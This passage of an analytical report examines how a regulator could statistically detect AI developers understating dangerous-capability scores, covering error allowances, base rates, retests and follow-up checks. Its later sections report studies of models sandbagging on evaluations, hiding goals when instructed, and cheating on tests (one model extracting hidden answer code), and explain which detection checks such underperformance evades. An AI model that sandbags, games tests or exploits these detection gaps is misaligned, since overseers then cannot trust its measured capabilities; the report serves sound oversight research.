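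The regulator can instead divide the 5% unequally. Suppose it gives 2% to each of two main tests, one in biology and one in cyber, and shares the remaining 1% among the other eight. In the running example, the line would be about 20 points below the prediction for the main tests and about 32 for the others. On a main test, the regulator would miss a 20-point understatement 48% of the time, compared with 71% under equal division. The family-wise rate still can't exceed 5%.

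The regulator could also test the scores in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that passes. This also controls the family-wise rate, but it suits the problem badly because a sound biology score would end the check before the regulator reached an understated cyber score.

The main tests should be ones whose results are still informative. Anthropic intends to drop its DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores reliably predict whether the designs would work in a laboratory. OpenAI is retiring the protein-binding test on which Astra scored 0%. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that each question had exactly one right answer. Tests like these shouldn't use up any of the allowance, however dangerous the subject.

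A regulator could also set separate 5% false-alarm limits for biology and cyber. This is defensible if the regulator discloses that it may then flag up to 10% of sound reports.

### Testing the average residual

Light testing across the board might make all ten scores 10 points too low, with none of them low enough to stand out. Averaging the residuals can reveal this, because independent errors partly cancel out while a shared understatement doesn't. If each residual has a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of m residuals has a standard deviation of

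σ × √((1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m)

In the running example, σ is about 9 points, including uncertainty about the curve. The table compares a 5% test of the average with Bonferroni tests of the ten scores, where at least one flag counts as a catch. For simplicity, the table treats σ as known, which puts the Bonferroni line at 23 points instead of 26.

| Correlation between domains | Flag line for the average | 10-point understatement of every score: caught by the average | Caught by Bonferroni |
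|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 97% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 7.8 points | 68% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 11.0 points | 44% | 32% |

When the domains are independent, the average is nearly always low enough to flag. The advantage of averaging shrinks as the correlation between domains rises, because ten scores that move together contain little more information than a few.

Averaging works badly when the developer has understated only one score. A 30-point understatement in biology lowers the average of ten residuals by 3 points. If the correlation between residuals is 0.2, a test of the average would catch the understatement about 16% of the time, compared with 78% for Bonferroni. A higher-than-predicted score in cyber could offset even that small drop.

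The two tests can share the 5% allowance, with 2.5% for the average and 2.5% for the individual scores. At a correlation of 0.2, the test on the average alone would catch the uniform 10-point understatement 56% of the time, and the individual tests would catch the isolated 30-point one about 70% of the time. Each test loses some power, but using both seems better than using either alone because a regulator rarely knows in advance which pattern to expect.

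A low average also has an innocent explanation that adding more domains can't rule out. If a developer has trained its model heavily for ordinary benchmarks, the general capability index and every prediction based on it will be too high, so the average residual will be negative even if all the dangerous-capability scores are sound.

### Choices made after seeing the report

Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg correct for the number of scores checked, but not for the different ways an analyst could have checked each one. An analyst who tries several methods and keeps the one that gives a flag has run several tests, even if they report only one. This can happen in good faith, because someone who already suspects a report may find a method more convincing when it confirms the suspicion.

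The choice of score can matter more than the threshold for flagging it. Anthropic reports that, on a test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of trials and had at least partial success in 87.2%, compared with 88.4% and 90.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 therefore trails by 36 percentage points on full exploits but by less than 3 when partial successes are included.

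Analysts also have to choose how to count refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The expert baseline, 80%, falls between the two. The gap of almost 27 points is larger than the Bonferroni threshold in the running example, so an analyst could flag a report just by comparing its raw score with a curve fitted to refusal-adjusted scores.

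Models can also rank differently on different versions of a test. On the updated version of the virology test with images, Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55, while on the older version Opus 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for its risk assessment, which seems right for scores this close, but they could still move a borderline residual across a flag line.

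The prediction method adds more choices. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested seven transformations of the scores with each of 12 prediction methods, or 84 combinations. They also had to decide how many scores a model or benchmark needed to be included, and they say other cutoffs would have been equally reasonable. Typical prediction errors were similar across the cutoffs they tried, but the prediction for one model can still change by several points.

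In an invented example, an analyst can choose between two indices, three calibration sets and two transformations, which gives 12 possible analyses of each score. The analyses use much of the same data, and their results have a correlation of 0.9. If the analyst flags a score whenever any of the 12 crosses its 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate more than doubles, from 5% to about 12%, even though the analyses are closely related. Across ten independent sound scores, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 40% to over 70%.

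#### Fixing the analysis in advance

The remedy is for the regulator to write down its whole analysis before the developer publishes its report. Medicine and the social sciences call this preregistration. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to developers in their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its criteria include whether a model report says what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. A regulator that judges such reports should meet the same standard.

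A specification for residual flags would have to settle at least these choices:

| Choice | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Index | One named index, frozen on a stated date, without the test under scrutiny |
| Calibration set | Every earlier model with a public score at comparable settings, except the developer's own |
| Score | Full successes on a single attempt, with refusals counted the same way for every model |
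| Curve | Logistic, with zeros moved to a stated value |
| Family | All eligible scores in one report |
| Error allowance | 2.5% for the average residual and 2.5% for individual scores, with stated weights |

Freezing the index matters because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models, so a model's value changes from one system card to the next. The changes are small compared with the stated uncertainty, but an analyst who could choose between snapshots would have another way to produce a flag.

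Developers also have to report enough detail for the regulator to follow the plan. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. Without these details, a regulator can't tell whether the new score is comparable with the earlier ones. The specification should include a rule for whether to leave out a score that lacks them or ask the developer to supply them.

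Tests change faster than regulators usually write rules. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed how it scores one public cyber benchmark, improved the grading of another and replaced two biology tests. The safest rule is to treat a changed test as new and start a new calibration set, unless someone reruns the earlier models on the changed test. This would leave many tests with too few models to support a flag, but the alternative is to let an analyst decide case by case which old scores still count.

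Publishing the rule seems better than keeping it secret, even though it lets a developer calculate how far it can understate a score without being flagged. Secrecy would offer limited protection, since most of the calibration scores are public and a developer could use them to estimate the threshold. It would also stop honest developers from using the rule to check their reports for mistakes before release.

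An analyst will sometimes notice a suspicious pattern that the specification didn't cover. The regulator can still ask the developer about it, but should record it as a lead instead of a flag, because the stated error rates don't apply to it. If the pattern seems important, the regulator can add a test for it to the specification before the developer's next model comes out.

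## How often a flag would be right

The probability that a flag is correct, called the precision, depends on the base rate as well as on the false-alarm and miss rates. Nobody has measured the base rate.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, f the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Understated scores that the regulator flags make up b × d of all scores, and sound scores that the regulator flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is therefore

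precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. With 20 earlier models, the running example gave a detection rate of 69% for a 20-point understatement and 28% for a 10-point one at the 5% flag line. At the 1% line, the detection rate for a 20-point understatement was 40%. These rates give the following precision:

| Base rate | 20 points too low, 5% false alarms | 10 points too low, 5% false alarms | 20 points too low, 1% false alarms |
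|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 5% | 29% |
| 5% | 42% | 23% | 68% |
| 10% | 61% | 38% | 82% |
| 20% | 78% | 58% | 91% |
| 50% | 93% | 85% | 98% |

Each column assumes that every understated score is too low by the same amount. If half were 10 points too low and half were 20, the detection rate at the 5% line would be the average of the two columns' rates, about 49%, and precision at a 5% base rate would be 34%.

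The same rule is easier to apply in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of understatement by d/f, which is 13.8 for a 20-point understatement at the 5% line. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the odds after a flag are 13.8 to 19, a probability of 42%. Most flags are correct only if the base rate exceeds f/(f + d), which is about 7% if understated scores are 20 points too low and 15% if they are 10 points too low.

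Precision is an average over all flags, and a score just past the flag line is much less likely to be understated than one far past it. Suppose 5% of scores are 20 points too low and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 points. A score with a shortfall of 16 points has a 19% chance of being understated, while one with a shortfall of 30 has an 88% chance. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, the 88% would fall to about 58%, because large shortfalls would be more common among sound scores. A regulator should therefore report the size of the shortfall along with the flag.

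### Documented cases

The best evidence on the base rate would be pairs of scores for the same model on the same test, one from the developer and one from a more thorough tester. Few such pairs are public, and three of the clearest appear in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices.

| Test | Developer's score | Other score | Gap | Apparent cause |
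|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.30 | Different set-up |
| AI research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | 0.57 | Credit for several attempts |
| A set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% | 95 points | Weak elicitation |

Both sets of AI research tasks come from RE-Bench, METR's collection of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. In the version Anthropic used, a score of 0 matches a solution the model receives at the start, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.

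METR had already obtained 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the four tasks that Anthropic used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so changing the tester made about ten times as much difference as changing the model. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, Anthropic attributes the difference from METR's scores to internal infrastructure and warns that the two sets aren't directly comparable. Anthropic had also modified the tasks, so some of the 0.30 gap between the testers' scores may come from a different test rather than weaker elicitation.

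A residual flag might have missed this gap because RE-Bench was new and few models had scores on it. If those scores had scattered as widely as the ones in the invented cyber test, the understatement would have had to be 39 points for a regulator with five earlier models to have an 80% chance of catching it.

Google itself found the discrepancy in its RE-Bench results, and an update to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives a score of 0.73, recalculated using METR's method. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the new calculation gave the model credit for several attempts. Google still concluded that the model had not reached a dangerous level, and the updated card still puts the model's average performance at roughly 10–30% of a human expert's. Both figures can be right, because the 10–30% describes a typical attempt and the 0.73 reflects the best of several.

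Whether the lower figure was an understatement depends on how easily a real user could pick out the best of several attempts. On RE-Bench tasks, a user can do this automatically because the tasks come with a scoring function. Someone planning a biological attack usually can't check each answer so easily, so crediting the best attempt would be harder to justify in that case.

The Meta case has the largest gap but probably the smallest consequence. Other researchers reached 100% on the same tests with better elicitation, so Meta's scores were far too low. But according to the post, the model still had no dangerous cyber capabilities, as Meta had concluded.

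Retests can also differ because the model has changed. Google notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance on cyber tests rose significantly after its original report, and says the likely reasons are further training of the model and better agent software. Only the gain from better software would show that the original test had under-elicited the model. Without separate scores for each change, nobody can tell how large that gain was.

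Most corrections in system cards don't help estimate the base rate. According to the change log for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered two general-benchmark scores by 0.1 points each, one of them after a better check found three more cases of cheating. The misconfigured test that OpenAI corrected for GPT-6 Astra measured medical answers. Among these cases, only Google's RE-Bench correction was a large upward change to a dangerous-capability score.

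Some outside testers have found nothing alarming. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend. METR ran its own measurement rather than repeating OpenAI's tests, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's scores were sound.

An outside test can also fail to produce a usable figure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A regulator using such a retest to judge a developer's score would first have to decide how to count cheating.

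### What critics and developers say about elicitation

The AI Lab Watch post describes several ways developers under-elicit. They may leave out tools the model needs, or accept failures that a user would fix, such as a model giving up early or putting its answer in the wrong format. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic had previously planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often.

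The post shows that large gaps between reported and true capabilities occur, but it can't show how common they are. It describes its examples as cherry-picked and says that a systematic analysis is impossible with public information. This evidence is too narrow to support its conclusion that reported capabilities are substantially, and sometimes massively, weaker than true ones. The examples are also dated, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on those tasks, which leaves little room for the kind of gap seen in 2025.

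Developers can point to real efforts to draw out their models' capabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic studied the model's failures on research tasks and rewrote its prompts to address them. On cyber tests, it allowed between five and 30 attempts and counted a success if any of them worked. It also tested a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual safety limits. This is much more generous than giving the public model one attempt. Google checked its best, median and worst RE-Bench runs for errors, and removed two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access, which it disallows for security reasons.

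The safety buffer in Google's alert thresholds is a reasonable defence of its safety decision, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

Safeguards can also lower scores. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, finds that most companies report tests run either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model, the elicitation or the safeguards. They also describe in-house teams working to aggressive commercial schedules, which makes honest mistakes more likely.

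### Improvable, material and deliberate

A regulator needs to know what share of scores are materially too low. Critics' evidence mostly concerns the share that better testing could raise, and public accusations tend to concern the share that someone lowered on purpose. These three shares are probably very different.

Almost any score can be improved. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally use, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by about the same number of percentage points, so testers had no obvious point at which to stop and call the score final.

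These results can also be used to estimate when a gap becomes material. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might be 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, it adds about 5.4, so a developer that used a little over a quarter of the larger budget would report a score 10 points too low. A well-funded misuser could easily afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. AISI cautions that the results cover only cyber tasks and that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software work.

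The software around the model matters too. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds, meaning programs that organise how a model plans, uses tools and checks its work. Five models attempted the same general-assistant tasks with each scaffold. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was at least 10 points for four of the five models:

| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
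|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points |

A software fault had interrupted many of the Claude runs. Without the affected runs, the gap for Opus 4.7 was 28 points.

The table compares the best scaffold with the worst, so it does not follow that four in five developers' scores are materially understated. A developer that picked one of the three scaffolds at random would lose between a third and two thirds of that gap on average, or about 5 to 9 points for a gap of 14. One of the scaffolds also had different tools from the other two. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. On the harder tasks, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would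 depend less on the scaffold.

A larger audit, *Frontier Lag*, doesn't give a base rate either. It covers 18,574 academic papers, and of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. But a missing detail doesn't prove that a score is too low, and developers' own reports may be better or worse than academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor, who carried out the audit, didn't rerun the tests, so they can't say how many results would change.

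There seems to be no public case of a developer deliberately lowering a dangerous-capability score. The documented low scores resulted from weak elicitation, different infrastructure and a change in scoring. Companies in other industries have deliberately manipulated tests, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests as an example. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that bad actors could train models to subvert dangerous-capability tests. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, since a successful deception would not be public.

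The model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. *Propensities Please* tested 13 open-weight reasoning models in situations that gave them an opportunity to misbehave. None reliably hid its behaviour from overseers unless the researchers set it up to do so. Models instructed to hide their goals did so, and some of them underperformed when they believed that a test measured a dangerous capability. Models can therefore sandbag in response to what a test is for, but the study provides little evidence of how often they do so uninstructed. The misbehaviour METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol mostly raised its score.

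Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a model trying to sandbag on only a few tasks produces unusually low results that are easier to notice, while underperforming on many makes its developer more likely to train the behaviour away when trying to improve the model. A residual flag is best suited to detecting a few unusually low results. But Redwood Research also warns that some capabilities may not follow predictable trends, and for those a departure from the trend is little evidence of sandbagging.

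Confusing these rates can lead a regulator to badly misread a flag. Suppose 20% of scores are 20 points too low, and one in 20 of those (1% of all scores) was deliberately understated. At the 5% line, 78% of flags would correctly identify a score that was too low, but only about 4% would identify a deliberate understatement, so a regulator who treated every flag as a sign of dishonesty would usually be wrong.

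A high base rate can make precision look good even when the flag is useless. If every developer under-elicits equally, the regulator still flags only about 5% of scores. Every flag would be correct, but so would a flag on a report picked at random. The detection rates in the precision table apply only to scores that are low compared with other developers' scores, so the base rate must be based on the same comparison.

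### Why known cases give a biased estimate

Retesting is the only way to find out that a score was understated, and nobody chooses which scores to retest at random. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve involved a partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 15 covered a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

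Limited access explains part of this pattern. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or model settings that outsiders can't use, and describes similar practices across the industry. Outsiders also can't repeat a test exactly without the developer's cooperation if the developer reports scores from a version without safeguards but releases only a safeguarded one.

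Partnerships create a different kind of selection, because a developer with reason to worry about an outside test may never agree to one. A developer that does agree may still have some control over what is published. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review.

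Large gaps are also more likely to be reported. A retest that raises a score from 5% to 100% is memorable, while one that comes within 2 points of the developer's score may not be published. Known cases therefore probably make the typical understatement look larger than it is, and a regulator relying on them would expect a higher detection rate than the flag can achieve.

A simple count can be far off. Suppose developers have published 1,000 scores, and 50 of them are understated. Outside testers retest 40, mostly ones that already look suspicious, and find that ten are understated.

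| Calculation | Apparent base rate | Precision at the 5% line |
|---|---|---|
| Ten known cases out of 1,000 scores | 1% | 12% |
| True rate | 5% | 42% |
| Ten known cases out of 40 retests | 25% | 82% |

The precision figures assume understatements of 20 points. Dividing the known cases by all published scores assumes that every score nobody retested is sound. If the known cases are divided by the number of retests instead, suspicious scores are treated as typical. The testers could correct for this if they knew how likely each score was to be retested, by giving more weight to the retested scores that were less likely to be chosen, but nobody has recorded those probabilities for the retests done so far.

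Outside testers can under-elicit as well. AISI caps one set of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and says that both choices understate what models can do. It keeps the cap because, without it, success rates are too high to compare models on longer tasks. AISI also found that no model could finish The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a developer and an outside tester both stopped at 10 million, their scores might agree closely and both be far too low.

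#### Estimating the base rate from the number of flags

The regulator could try to avoid retests by working backwards from the share of scores it flags. If that share is q, rearranging the earlier formula gives

base rate = (q − f) / (d − f)

If the regulator flags 8.2% of scores, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 69%, the estimated base rate is 5%. But with 100 independent scores, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the result is consistent with a base rate of zero or one above 10%.

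The answer also depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. Ignoring the uncertainty in a curve fitted to 20 models would make the true rate 8% rather than the assumed 5%, and the same number of flags would then imply a base rate of only 0.3%. Collecting more scores wouldn't fix this error.

### Measuring the base rate with random retests

Random selection removes the bias. The regulator lists every eligible score, picks some by lottery after the developers publish them, and has an independent team retest the same model versions with strong elicitation. Picking scores after publication stops a developer from taking more care only on the evaluations it expects to be retested.

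Finding no understated scores sets an upper limit on the base rate. If the base rate is b, the probability that n independent retests find none is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest base rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the precision at each upper limit, for 20-point understatements and a 5% false-alarm rate.

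| Random retests, none understated | Upper limit on the base rate | Precision at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 83% |
| 20 | 14% | 69% |
| 30 | 10% | 59% |
| 60 | 5% | 41% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 12% |

After 20 clean retests, the share of flags that are correct could still be anywhere from zero to 69%. After 60, the regulator would know that most flags were probably false alarms.

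The limits are slightly tighter when the regulator samples a large part of a small group. Twelve models with ten scores each make 120 scores. If the regulator retested 60 of them at random and found none understated, at most four of the 120 could plausibly be understated, or 3.3% instead of 5%.

Estimating the base rate itself takes many more retests. For a margin of error of m at 95% confidence, the regulator needs roughly

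n = 1.96² × b × (1 − b) / m²

Measuring a base rate of 5% to within 2.5 percentage points would take about 290 retests, more than two years' worth of scores at 120 a year. Even then, the share of flags that are right could be anywhere from 26% to 53%. Measuring a base rate of 20% to within 5 points would take about 250 retests.

A much smaller programme of 20 random retests seems a sensible start, because it could still show whether understatement is rare or common. The chance of finding at least two understated scores is 93% if 20% of all scores are understated, but under 2% if only 1% are. This matters because about seven in eight flags would be false alarms at the 1% rate, while more than three quarters would be correct at the 20% rate.

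The 20 scores should come from as many models as possible, because the scores in one report probably all come from the same team using the same computing budget. If understatement had a correlation of 0.5 between scores in the same report, the formula for effective sample size would count ten retests from each of two reports as fewer than four independent ones. One retest from each of 20 models would avoid this problem but might take more than a year to collect.

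The regulator could give some scores a higher chance of selection than others. For example, it could retest a random half of bioweapons scores and a random tenth of the rest, then count each bioweapons result as two scores and each other result as ten. This would focus retesting on the most severe risks without biasing the estimate, though the extra weight on the less frequently tested scores would make it less precise.

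Retests also have to be accurate enough to measure a small base rate. If they catch only 80% of material understatements, 60 clean results put the upper limit on the base rate at about 6% instead of 5%. False positives are a bigger problem. On a 40-task test with a success rate of 50%, each score has a standard error of up to 7.9 points, so a second run of a sound test could score at least 10 points higher than the first up to 19% of the time. Counting every such rise as an understatement would give an apparent base rate above 20% even if the true one were 5%. The independent team would need to run the test several times, both with the developer's set-up and with its own, and count only the improvement that stronger elicitation reliably produced.

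## What a follow-up test adds

At a 5% base rate with 20-point understatements, a flag would be right 42% of the time. That is too weak to support an accusation, but a regulator can use the flag to decide where to look more closely. Medical screening works the same way, with a cheap test picking out the patients who need an expensive one. How much the second test adds depends on its error rates and on whether it goes wrong for the same reasons as the first.

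### Testing in two stages

Suppose the regulator concludes that a score is understated only if the residual flag and a follow-up test both point that way. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rates multiply and so do the detection rates:

combined false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

combined detection rate = d₁ × d₂

Here f₁ and d₁ are the flag's rates, 5% and 69% in the running example, and f₂ and d₂ are the follow-up's. If the follow-up confirms 90% of understated scores and wrongly confirms 10% of sound ones, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.5% and the combined detection rate is 62%. Among 4,000 scores, the results would be:

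| | Understated | Sound | Share understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Flagged | 138 | 190 | 42% |
| Flagged, then confirmed | 124 | 19 | 87% |
| Flagged, then cleared | 14 | 171 | 7.5% |

A positive follow-up result multiplies the odds of understatement by 0.90/0.10, or nine, raising the probability from 42% to 87%. Only 328 of the 4,000 scores need the expensive test.

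A stricter flag line could also reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but it would miss 71% of 20-point understatements, compared with 38% for the two tests together.

A reliable follow-up test also lets the regulator flag smaller shortfalls. Moving the flag line from 15.6 points below the prediction to about 12 would double the flag's false-alarm rate to 10%, but the flag would catch 81% of 20-point understatements. Together, the flag and follow-up would have a 1% false-alarm rate and catch 73% of these understatements, compared with 40% for the flag alone at the same false-alarm rate. Moving the line would require about 540 follow-up tests instead of 328.

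A score that passes the follow-up isn't quite as trustworthy as one that was never flagged. In the table, 7.5% of cleared scores are understated, compared with 5% of all scores.

### When both tests make the same mistake

The multiplication fails if whatever caused the flag also affects the follow-up. Suppose the regulator follows up a low cyber score by checking the model's score on a second cyber test against the same general capability index. Both scores will look too low if the index is too high because the developer trained heavily for ordinary benchmarks, or if the model really is weak at cyber tasks.

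The next table assumes that the two tests' errors follow a bell curve. The follow-up still has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate across all scores, but its rates among flagged scores are different.

| Correlation between errors | Flagged sound scores wrongly confirmed | Flagged understated scores confirmed | Probability of understatement after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 87% |
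| 0.5 | 39% | 95% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 99% | 50% |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for any real follow-up test.

Shared causes can also hide understatement. Suppose for half of the understated scores, the follow-up team has the same small computing budget as the developer and gets the same low result. The follow-up's detection rate would then fall from 90% to 45%. A confirmed flag would still be right 77% of the time, but a cleared score would have a 31% chance of being understated. A small shared budget could easily cause this problem on long cyber tasks such as The Last Ones, which no model finishes on a small budget.

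A good follow-up should therefore avoid both the general index and the developer's own test settings.

### Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers

One kind of follow-up looks at which questions the model got right rather than how many. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose main detection rates appeared earlier, did this in August 2026 using item response theory, a set of methods from human exams. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in all, and fitted a curve to each question:

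probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

This is the curve used earlier to predict test scores, applied here to single questions. θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's slope.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly, 50% for a medium one and 10% for a hard one. The probability that it gets the easy and medium questions right and the hard one wrong is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 40.5%. The probability that it gets only the easy one wrong is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Both patterns give two correct answers out of three, but the second is 81 times less likely.

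Over a whole test, the usual measure is

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

where l is the logarithm of the probability of the model's full set of answers. A very negative l_z means that the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated l_z for 171 unmanipulated models on 196 requests for harmful help, and put the cutoff at −0.87 so that 10% of these models fell below it. They then prompted models to change their behaviour on some or all of the requests.

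| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs caught | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 | 90% | 74–98% |
| Only where a set phrase appeared | 29 of 30 | 97% | 83–100% |
| Every request | 11 of 31 | 35% | 19–55% |

The intervals, calculated here from the run counts, treat the runs as independent. The 35% combines three prompt wordings with very different results. Two led to detection in about one run in five, and the third in seven of ten.

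A model that changes its behaviour on every request is hard to catch this way because its answers look like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. The second check can catch it by comparing the model with its own past results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and flagged any run whose estimate had moved too far from the earlier one. The median shift was 1.69 units on the ability scale when models changed their behaviour on every request, and 0.24 to 0.35 when they changed it selectively. Flagging runs caught by either check raised detection to 94–97% for all three kinds of run.

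They give no false-alarm rate for the combined check, which matters because accepting either signal, rather than requiring both, raises that rate. If the comparison with past results also had a 10% false-alarm rate, and the two checks' errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag 19% of genuine models. With 95% detection, a positive result would multiply the odds of understatement by five. If it followed a residual flag, the probability of understatement would be 78%, lower than the 87% from a single check with 90% detection and 10% false alarms.

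There are bigger reasons not to use these rates for a dangerous-capability score. The prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and refusing a harmful request counted as correct. The models therefore changed their scores by refusing more, not by pretending to lack a skill. A model that hides what it knows about virology might leave a different pattern. Models trained to underperform might also be harder to catch than prompted ones, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their experiments don't show that the methods would work on a model trained to evade them.

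The practical obstacle for regulators is that developers seldom publish results for individual questions. Developers could report which questions a model got right without revealing the questions themselves, which would keep dangerous material private. But a regulator would also need these results for many earlier models to estimate each question's difficulty. Test length may be less of a problem. Cutting the test from 196 questions to 100 barely changed the detection rates with one of the prompt wordings, though this may not hold for a bioweapons test with only 33 questions.

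Answer patterns would probably complement a residual flag well, because the flag uses only the total score and l_z mostly ignores the total. The two tests' errors might still be related. A developer that leaves exploit writing out of its training data could produce a model that really can't answer easy exploit questions but can answer hard questions on other cyber topics. That model would have both a low total and a strange answer pattern.

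### Scores worse than guessing

Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. On 50 such questions, a guesser gets 17 or fewer right less than 2% of the time, so a score that low suggests the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. Honest patients are rarely misjudged this way, but the test misses most patients who fake, because few of them score that low.

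*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same idea on three small language models. Each model was told to underperform and answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. All 12 combinations of model and subject scored above the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it but tended to choose options in the middle of the list, whether or not they were correct.

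The two models that did not follow the instruction to do badly could still avoid correct answers when given the more precise instruction to pick the least likely option. Both then scored well below chance, as low as 2.4% in one subject.

In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to see whether Llama-3-8B was choosing by position. It chose option E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the options rotated, it scored 72.1% when E was correct and 4.3% when A was. An uneven spread of answers could therefore reveal underperformance even when the total score looks plausible. However, only one model complied with the prompt to underperform, the main preregistered test gave an ambiguous result, and the false-alarm rate is unknown. Cacioli also expects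 that a more sophisticated model might not show this pattern.

Below-chance tests would rarely help with the understatements considered here. On a four-option test, a model that should score 73% would have to lose more than 48 points to fall below chance, and a residual flag would usually catch a much smaller drop. Practical tasks such as attacking a network have no options to guess from, so chance performance is close to zero and no score can be significantly below it.

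### Blind trials and retesting after fine-tuning

Answer-pattern and below-chance tests can be run on answers the model has already given. A tester with access to the model can do more, but one blind trial suggests that telling sandbaggers from ordinary models is hard even with that access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave a detecting team five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Each sandbagger scored at least 10 points below what it could achieve on some task, while the three benign models scored at most 5 points below the models they came from. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified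 two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

All three benign models were falsely flagged, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 29% to 100%. The other team had also built the benign models to look suspicious, which no honest developer would do. In an easier practice round with simpler models, basic methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger.

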